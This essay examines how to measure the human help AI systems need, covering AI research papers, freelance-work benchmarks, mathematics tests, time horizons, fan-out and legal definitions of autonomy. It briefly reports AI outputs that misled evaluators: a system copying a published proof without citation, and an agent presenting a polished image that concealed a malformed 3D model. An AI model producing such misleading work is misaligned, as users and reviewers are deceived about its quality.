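The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. Sakana AI had arranged in advance to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never made a final decision. According to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the high-scoring paper. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

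One success out of three submissions does not mean that a third of the system's papers were good enough to pass peer review. If the system had written five papers for each idea, for example, the three submissions would have been the best of 15. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they were testing whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, not how often it could do so.

Lu and colleagues also argue that choosing among finished papers is not an intervention in the science, and they compare it to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They add that without any filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost.

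This is a good argument if the task was to write papers, but someone who asks for a publishable paper doesn't want to search a pile of drafts for it. The selection also took skill, since one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues point out that they could have avoided the final selection by sending every paper to peer review. The reviewers would then have had to do the selecting, which would have moved the human work outside the task without reducing it.

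The boundary also affects the system's level on King's scale. A single run looks close to level 4, because the system starts from a broad theme and ends with a written conclusion, but the whole project looks more like level 2, where people repeatedly select what goes forward.

### Would a client accept the work?

Freelance work has a clearer end than research, because the client either accepts the result or doesn't. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether AI agents can do whole projects. It includes 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

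An agent gets the written brief and the input files, and must return everything the client asked for. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators judged the work as a whole because detailed checklists had often failed to show whether a project was finished, especially in design, where work could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

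In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, out of about $144,000 for the full set. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete. For example, a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores had risen considerably by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the top score as 16.1%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), that figure covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The 15.8% figure probably comes from the full set.

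The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% can't be attributed to better models alone, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents a better harness. It included over 30 professional applications and allowed up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. None of this counts as human help, since the same harness was used for every project.

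The projects are whole in that an agent has to deliver everything in the brief. However, the brief came from a freelancer who had already finished the job, and the researchers asked the freelancers about anything unclear or missing. The researchers also left out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team. The agent therefore starts after someone else has established what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could automate whole professions. Passing all 240 projects would not show that an agent could find a client, agree on a price or explain why the client's first idea won't work.

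### The last two hours

The automation rate gives no credit for a project that is nearly finished, which may seem harsh. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, and a system can do all of it except for two hours of human work. The system has automated 95% of the job, and the saving in human time is at most twentyfold, because $40 / 2 = 20$. More generally, if a system automates a share $a$ of the hours, then

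$$\text{saving in human time} \leq \frac{1}{1 - a}$$

The limit is 10 when $a$ is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. Going from 95% to 99% removes only another 1.6 hours from the 40-hour job, but it makes the greatest possible saving five times as large. The actual saving is often smaller because the person may need extra time to understand what the system has done. If that takes three hours when $a$ is 95%, the person spends five hours in total and the saving is eightfold.

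The system has not done the whole job in any of these cases. This hardly matters to someone with a single job to do, who still saves most of a working week. But a company that wants a thousand such jobs done still has to find 2,000 hours of human work, so the number of people available limits how many jobs it can do, however many copies of the system it runs.

It also matters when the two hours fall. If they all come at the end, the person can do the work whenever it is convenient. If they are split into 24 five-minute interruptions, someone has to be available throughout the job.

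The hours a task takes a person are also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that agents still cannot do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. So the last two hours of a job might need a specialist the user doesn't have.

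Without those two hours, the rest of the work may be worth very little, as when a driverless truck pulls over before delivering its load.

### Does checking belong to the task?

After a system finishes, people often still have to check the result. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, counts this checking as part of the task. Its scale runs from 0 to 4, and a system can reach level 3 only if people don't routinely have to verify its work. The survey puts both versions of The AI Scientist at level 2, even though they cover every stage from idea to manuscript, because researchers still have to judge whether the results are valid, new and reproducible.

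The successful workshop paper is good evidence for this view. It reported that a method for helping neural networks generalise did not work. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. They also found a caption that misinterpreted its figure. The reviewers had recommended the paper anyway. The system had finished the task if the goal was to get good enough scores from the reviewers, but not if it was to produce a result that other scientists could rely on, because someone still had to find and fix these problems.

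On the other hand, people often check each other's work without concluding that the worker needed help. A client looks at a logo before paying for it, and the designer has still made the whole logo. Journals send papers to reviewers partly because scientists often miss their own mistakes. If a check by anyone else meant that the work was not end to end, hardly any human scientist would do research end to end. A check that finds nothing wrong also doesn't change the result, just like an approval that the user always gives.

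A reasonable compromise is to include the checks a competent worker would make before handing over the work, and to exclude the user's decision to accept it. A professional would normally open a file before sending it to make sure it works, but 17.6% of the deliverables in the first round of the Remote Labor Index had corrupted files or similar problems. In the later round, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed.

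A user's check also contributes more when the user often finds something wrong. If a system's work is almost always good, the user can check a few samples or none. At an automation rate of 15.8%, a client would have to reject about five of every six projects, so checking is a substantial part of getting a usable result.

Checking the result need not take long for some kinds of work. Evaluators in the first round took an average of 11.4 minutes per deliverable, far less than the hours needed to do the project. However, they could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a real client would not have. Research is probably harder to check, and a workshop abstract on *The AI Scientist-v2* lists the time needed to verify AI outputs among the remaining challenges.

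Developers can make checking part of the system only if the system is good at it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.3%. The Center attributes this to the fact that a judge has to operate the same professional software as the agent that did the work, and current agents are weak at this.

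Mathematics is an exception because a computer can check any proof written in Lean, even one far too long for anyone to read, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. But this check only establishes that a proof is correct. Zimmer and colleagues also leave the researcher to confirm that a result is original and decide whether it is worth publishing.

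## Measuring how much help a system needs

In an invented example, we can assume that two hours of a forty-hour job need a person, but for a real system someone has to measure this. Watching people use the system isn't enough, because they often step in when it would have managed alone. A system that fails without help might have needed only a password. Researchers therefore either control how much help a system gets during a test, or record what people do in ordinary use and try to work out why they do it.

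### Adding help until the system succeeds

An ordinary benchmark measures the share of tasks that an agent completes. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which measures the least help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, $T$. The agent has a user on standby, who may be a person or another AI model acting as one.

In the first round, the user gives no help. An agent that reaches $T$ is at level 5, where the user only observes. If the agent does not, the user acts as an approver in the next round, then as a consultant, and so on until the agent reaches $T$. The user logs every contact, and evaluators use the logs to assign a level.

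Suppose a company tests an agent on 50 expense claims. For each one, the agent has to read the receipts, apply the company's rules and submit a form. The company sets $T$ at 90%:

| Round | What the user may do | Correct claims | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 31 | 62% |
| 2 | Supply passwords, approve or reject actions | 41 | 82% |
| 3 | Also answer questions and comment on drafts | 46 | 92% |

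The agent succeeds when the user is a consultant, so it is at level 3. If the company had set $T$ at 80%, the same results would have put the agent at level 4, so a level means little without its threshold. The result is also close. If the agent's true success rate with a consultant is 92%, its score on a batch of 50 claims has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{50}} \approx 0.038$$

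or 3.8 percentage points. Another batch could easily come in under 90%, and the company would then have to try level 2.

The level also leaves out most of what the company learned. If the claims that succeed in one round also succeed in the next, the agent needed no help with 31 claims, a password or an approval for ten, and an answer or comment for five. It failed the other four even with a consultant. A manager deciding how many staff to assign to the agent would find these numbers more useful than "level 3".

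Evaluators who start with no help need five rounds to establish that an agent is at level 1. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect, then giving less help if the agent succeeds and more if it fails. A company that guessed level 3 would need only two rounds in this example. But this shortcut is reliable only if more help never makes the results worse, and Feng and colleagues argue that users can introduce errors when the material is too complex for them. An agent might fail with a consultant but succeed alone, and evaluators who started at level 3 would miss this.

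The result also depends on the helper. An experienced accountant will give better answers than a new employee, and anyone who watched the agent fail in round 1 already knows where it goes wrong. A careful evaluator would need new claims or a new helper for each round. Feng and colleagues only sketch the method and report no results from it, but the experiment that let coding agents ask questions about freelance jobs has a similar design.

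An assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs. Feng and colleagues mean something slightly different by autonomy, which they treat as a design decision. The two agree when the design requires help. For example, an agent that must wait for approval before submitting a form will submit nothing in round 1, however well it understands expenses. They differ when the design merely allows help, as with the driverless car that has a steering wheel its passenger never needs.

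### One request and no further contact

Many tests of AI systems amount to the first round of an assisted evaluation, because they give the system a task and no help. A well-controlled test also provides information that announcements of AI breakthroughs usually lack. Adamczewski and Bloom list what is missing, taking most of their points from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost, and outsiders can't tell how far a mathematician steered the search. Adamczewski and Bloom ran their own test on 68 Erdős problems. They fixed the problems in advance, gave every model the same harness and $300 per problem, and reported every result.

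The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, had few of these controls. Anyone could try the ten problems, and participants ran their own systems. The rules disallowed human mathematical input, according to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, yet OpenAI staff suggested strategies for their model to retry. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) notes that nobody could independently check whether people had helped. The organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

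For the second round, the organisers ran all the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) rates the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in the first round. Between May 28 and June 1, the organisers copied each system's code onto a fresh cloud computer, gave the system a file with ten problems and let it run for up to 24 hours. The system could call AI models over the internet and download papers, but it had to solve the problems with no further interaction. Every system had to use publicly available models, and its developers had to let the organisers publish its code and logs.

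Mathematicians had already solved the problems, with proofs of at most eight pages, but had not published the solutions. The organisers first tested several models on the problems with a limit of 30 minutes, and none solved any of the ten in the final set. The success rates therefore apply to problems that weaker systems or shorter runs had failed to solve, and might be higher on an ordinary sample of research questions.

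Thirty experts graded the solutions under animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, that hid which system had produced each one. At least two referees read each solution. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. If a proof contained a mistake, the revisions counted as minor if the referees decided that a competent mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction.

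| System | Main model | Passed, out of 10 | Essentially flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | $1,014 |

Seven problems were each solved by at least one system. Software faults corrupted parts of Momus's run and probably worsened its results. UCLA's harness earned a pass on the same number of problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, but cost about forty times as much.

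OpenAI supplied one prompt for all ten problems, which told ChatGPT to "work very hard" and not to return until it had a complete proof. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt included similar encouragement, but here the wording was the same for every problem, so it counts as part of the system under the rule for context.

A passing result was not always usable as it stood. On problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted a published paper, in places line by line, without citing it. The mathematics was good enough to pass, but Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author's paper for this.

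The failures show roughly how much help a system would have needed, which a pass rate does not. One referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10. The mathematician who contributed the problem had estimated that a strong graduate student would take two or three weeks to prove the result and write it up. The system may have saved a person more than half the work, although an expert's days and a student's weeks are not directly comparable. On problem 4, by contrast, no system made substantial progress.

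Even this test raised a question about retries. ProofCouncil returned nothing on problem 6 because errors from OpenAI's servers lasted longer than the harness was built to wait. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's essentially flawless solution to the same problem came from a separate retry. If a server error also prompted that retry, it involved no mathematical guidance and hardly counts as help, but it still made a difference of one problem out of ten. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved the problem without the server errors.

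Castelvecchi points out that the rule about public models excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so the test could not show what the strongest systems of the time could do alone. The test also didn't count the work people did on the harnesses beforehand. The ETH team, for example, had asked mathematicians for practice problems and received 30 within days. This work doesn't make the runs less autonomous, because it prepared the system for a whole class of tasks. But a mathematician who gives a new kind of problem to an untuned system may get worse results.

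The third round, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems with proofs of at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system again had one attempt per question and no further interaction. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the academic harness MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

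First Proof (2026) reports that both leading systems solved two more problems in October than in June. The June results suggest that ProofCouncil solved three more, unless First Proof counts the problem it lost to server errors in June as solved. The problems and the grading had both changed, so the gains are only a rough measure of progress. The fall in cost is clearer, from $117 in June to $36 in October for OpenAI's entry.

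This round also gave negative marks for wrong answers, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a bad proof. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Knowing when to decline matters because a user who can't check a proof has to trust it. However, GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems and got 70% right, compared with 60% of the answers Siege submitted. With so few problems, the difference could easily be chance.

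### The length of tasks a system can finish alone

First Proof's problems were all hard, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that range from very easy to very hard and looks for the point at which they start to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success.

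People with the relevant skills first attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Each model then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, with a harness but no human help. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

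where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half. For example, with a horizon of eight hours and $\beta = 1$, the model has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. Someone who needs the work to succeed four times out of five should therefore look at the 80% horizon, which in this example is only a quarter as long.

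*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little more than threefold a year. In March 2026, Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR published a longer and more varied set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

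A one-week horizon means that the system fails about half the time on tasks that would take a person a week. The system itself may finish such a task in an hour, so the horizon does not mean that someone can leave it running for a week. A user who gave it ten of these tasks could expect about five to fail, perhaps without any sign that something was wrong. A long run is also no evidence of a long horizon, because an agent can run all night when it is stuck.

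The horizon also doesn't measure how much help an agent would have needed to complete the tasks it failed. Suppose two agents each complete half of a set of 40-hour tasks. One fails the rest because it lacks a single fact that its user could supply in a minute, and the other produces unusable work. Both have the same horizon, but the first needs far less help. To distinguish them, METR would have to run a second round with a user available to help, as in an assisted evaluation.

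Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that they were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Some of the November tasks called for judgement. In one, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. "About a working week" is therefore best read as a week of software work whose result a computer can check.

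Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all of the older tasks, few of which were very long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%.

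In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects comparisons between older models more than it affects the latest estimates, since current horizons are far beyond 30 minutes.

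### How long a person can look away

How long a user can leave a system alone is a standard measure in robotics. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) describes a simple robot that drives in the direction its user chooses until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The robot's *neglect time* is how long it keeps making acceptable progress after the user stops paying attention. *Interaction effort* is roughly how long the user then needs to get it going again.

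If $NT$ is the neglect time and $IE$ the interaction effort, the share of the user's time that one robot takes up is

$$RAD = \frac{IE}{IE + NT}$$

Olsen and Goodrich call this "robot attention demand". Its inverse is the *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once:

$$FO = \frac{1}{RAD} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

The same arithmetic works for software agents. Suppose a programmer spends five minutes reviewing an agent's work and writing the next request, and the agent then works usefully for 20 minutes. The agent takes up 20% of the programmer's time, and the fan-out is $25/5 = 5$. A better model that worked usefully for 45 minutes would raise the fan-out to 10. With the original model, a clearer summary of the agent's work that cut the programmer's five minutes to two and a half would raise the fan-out from 5 to 9.

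This measure includes the time a person spends giving instructions, unlike a count of interventions after the request. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts only descriptions in formal logic. The robot might run for a long time without help, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its user has less free time than before. A mathematician who has to translate a question into Lean before an agent can start has the same problem.

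Neglect time alone can mislead, because developers can increase it by making the system slower. If the programmer's agents worked at half speed, each would run for 40 minutes before needing attention, and the fan-out would rise from 5 to 9. But the programmer would still spend five minutes on each piece of work, so nine slow agents would produce no more than five fast ones. Olsen and Goodrich therefore also measure how well the team performs the task.

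In practice, people usually manage fewer robots than the formula predicts. Interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the user has to remember what each one is doing and two robots may need attention at the same moment. There may also be too little work for all the robots, such as when ten robots have only two targets to reach.

Interaction effort is hard to observe, because a user looking at a screen may not be thinking about the robot. One way to measure it is to give people a second task. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while steering a robot, and they did much more arithmetic when the robot needed less guidance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use neglect tolerance to work out how much multitasking a robot and its interface allow. Olsen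 and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure how many robots people keep active and how long each stays active, then calculate the interaction effort from those. If each robot is active for 25 minutes per instruction and a person keeps five active, the interaction effort is about five minutes per instruction.

Waymo's ratio of cars to remote workers gives a rough limit of the same kind. There are roughly 43 cars per worker on duty, so if all the cars were on the road, each could use at most about 1.4 minutes of a worker's time per hour on average. The figure leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

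Neglect time can be measured in a test or during ordinary use, and the two can give different results. In a test, an evaluator starts the robot at a random place and times how long it makes progress. In ordinary use, the measurement ends whenever the user gives a new instruction, even if the robot was doing well. Olsen and Goodrich found that users sometimes stepped in before the robot had detected a problem, for example because they could see it heading into a dead end. But a user who doesn't trust the robot will also step in early when nothing is wrong.

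*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the time a robot can operate by itself from the time its user thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the user's estimate gets worse. In an experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the paper's new model predicted it better. A company could therefore get more out of its robots without improving them, by teaching staff when to leave them alone.

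### What users do in practice

Companies that run AI agents can collect this kind of data from very large numbers of users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic recorded how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping, whether users approved its actions one by one, and how often they interrupted it.

The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This is much less than the five-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, but the figures don't conflict because they measure different things. METR's horizon is the time a person would need for a task at the edge of the model's ability, while the run length is the time the agent spent working on whatever its users asked for.

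The runs lengthened fairly smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. If better models were the only reason, one would expect jumps when new ones came out. Anthropic takes the smooth increase as a sign that the models could already work more independently than people let them. Users may have come to trust the agent, set it more ambitious tasks or learned to write better requests, but run lengths alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

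New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Approvals and interruptions therefore give conflicting pictures of how much experienced users supervise the agent, probably because these users supervise it differently. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, since they can reject a bad action before it happens, while users who let the agent run have to stop it when it goes wrong.

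It is risky to infer that an agent has become more able because its user supervises it less. Suppose a user approves every action for a month, finds nothing to reject and turns the approvals off. The agent now looks much more autonomous in the record, although it hasn't changed. The record would look the same if the user had turned approvals off out of boredom and mistakes were now getting through. A record of interruptions can instead overstate how much help the agent needs, because it includes cases where the agent would have recovered by itself or the user changed their mind.

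Task results can help settle which explanation is right. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A fall in help is better evidence of growing ability when success also rises, although the staff were also gaining experience during those months. Withholding help in a random sample of sessions and comparing the results would give stronger evidence. A company can easily do this with harmless tasks, but it would be hard to justify with risky ones.

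### Reading the code instead

All these methods require someone to run the agent, which costs money and can cause harm if the agent does something dangerous. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose reading its code. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models, and rated each one as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

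- what actions the agent can take
- how far its environment restricts it
- whether its developers fixed the order of its steps
- how often it consults a person
- how easily a person can see what it is doing

Some of this is easy to find. For example, an inspector can read AutoGen's setting for human input in seconds. It has three values: "always" makes an agent seek input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until a person ends the run, and "never" means it doesn't wait for anyone. Three researchers rated ten applications on human involvement and put seven in the highest category, which means the agent never consults its user.

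The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was similar for human involvement (0.65) but only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers can add their own tools that AutoGen's settings don't show. Even the setting for human input can be misleading, since one agent may consult the user while directing several others that never do.

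Cihon and colleagues also measure what an agent can affect, as well as how much help it gets. An agent that can run any code on an unprotected computer scores higher on two attributes than one confined to a few tools, even if both finish their tasks without contacting anyone. This makes sense for assessing risk, but a total score would mix the two measures.

When only human involvement is being measured, inspecting the code comes closer to Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy than an assisted evaluation does, because the code records what the developers designed. Feng and colleagues accept inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how users and agents interact. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click,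 and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. The code can show where each agent has to stop for a person, but someone would have to run both agents to find out whether either would have failed without that person.

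## How laws and company policies define acting without human help

An evaluator can report that an agent needed an approval for ten expense claims and an answer for five. A legal rule usually has to put each case in one of two categories, which can determine whether a weapon needs a special review or whether anyone owns the copyright in a picture. Several of these rules refer to what a person does after giving an instruction, but a system that gets one command and no further help can fall into either category.

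### Weapons that select their own targets

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this version shortens the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so help from another computer still doesn't count as intervention.

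The definition depends on what the weapon can do. A weapon that could fire without an operator is autonomous even if an operator watches every shot and can override it. The directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised". This definition is closer to Molina's view of autonomy than to Feng and colleagues', since a driverless car with a steering wheel that nobody needs would also count as autonomous.

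A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, time its shots and steer itself. A "fire and forget" missile can therefore be semi-autonomous even though nobody controls it after launch.

An operator could tell an armed drone to "destroy that tank" or to "destroy any tank of this model in the valley". Both commands are short, and the drone might carry out either without further help. The operator selects the target in the first case, but the drone selects it in the second, because under the directive a particular formation of tanks can be a "specific target group" but a model of tank cannot. The commands differ in how much they leave open, which is Molina's abstraction gap applied to a single decision.

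Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and two of them plus another official have to approve it again before the military fields it. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that intercept attacks on bases or crewed vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

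The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist. The directive instead requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could presumably exercise some of that judgment before activation, by deciding where and for how long to use the weapon. Even a weapon that can act alone must stop or get more input from its operator if it cannot finish an engagement within limits like these.

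The directive also excludes some things that seem to fit its definition. It doesn't apply to mines, even though a mine needs no operator once someone has armed it. It doesn't apply to cyber capabilities either, so it wouldn't cover an AI agent that broke into an enemy network on one command.

Software that proposes targets for an operator to approve is harder to classify. It can formally be part of a semi-autonomous system as long as the operator keeps control over which targets are selected. But an operator who approves hundreds of proposals without checking them authorizes the targets while exercising very little judgment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that treating the whole "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system would require a new definition.

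In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The American wording does not bind other countries, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows why the wording matters. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures against the company. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes Anthropic's red line as weapons that select and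 engage targets "with no human involvement". Taken literally, this covers fewer weapons than the directive's definition, because an operator-supervised weapon is autonomous under the directive but involves a human. Human Rights Watch adds that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently removed the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

### How little autonomy the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, a system needs only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" to meet this part of the definition.

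The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 set a very low threshold for autonomy. They exclude systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system still qualifies if a person must type in every input, as long as it generates an output that nobody has controlled manually or specified exactly. A chatbot that answers one question therefore has enough autonomy, and so does an agent that must get permission before every step.

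The Act distinguishes AI from other software almost entirely through another part of its definition, which requires the system to *infer* how to produce its outputs. A simple thermostat, autonomous by Molina's definition, probably has the "degree of independence" that recital 12 describes, but it isn't an AI system under the Act because it only follows rules that people wrote. The guidelines similarly exclude a chess program that relies on classical search and hand-written rules for judging positions, although it can play a whole game by itself.

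The amount of human work matters more in the Act's risk categories. AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment is normally "high-risk", which brings stricter obligations, but there are exceptions for AI that only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves something a person has already finished. If a recruiter tells one agent to put a pile of CVs into a standard format and another to rank the applicants, both might finish without help. The first could be exempt, but the second would be high-risk because ranking people by their personal characteristics is profiling, which the exceptions don't cover. The classification thus depends on how much of the hiring decision the recruiter has handed over, and a system can do a whole small task without becoming high-risk.

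### Can a prompt make its writer an author?

American copyright law requires a human author. If a person types "paint a cat reading a newspaper" and an AI system produces the picture, the person owns the copyright only if they contributed enough to the picture.

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that with current technology "prompts do not alone provide sufficient control" to make users the authors of the output. Its example was a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system ignored some instructions, filled in what the prompt left out, including the cat's breed and pose, and added an out-of-place human hand to the newspaper. The Office also observed that the same prompt can produce many different pictures.

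A wider abstraction gap weakens the user's claim to be an author. Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single hands-off prompt, which is good evidence that the model found the proof about primitive sets by itself. For the same reason, Price would probably have no copyright in the text the model wrote.

Writing more prompts doesn't necessarily make a user the author of the result. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because Allen would not exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. In its 2025 report, the Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, since the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. On this view, choosing the best of hundreds of pictures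 does not make the user its author, even though choosing the best of ten proofs can count as substantial help.

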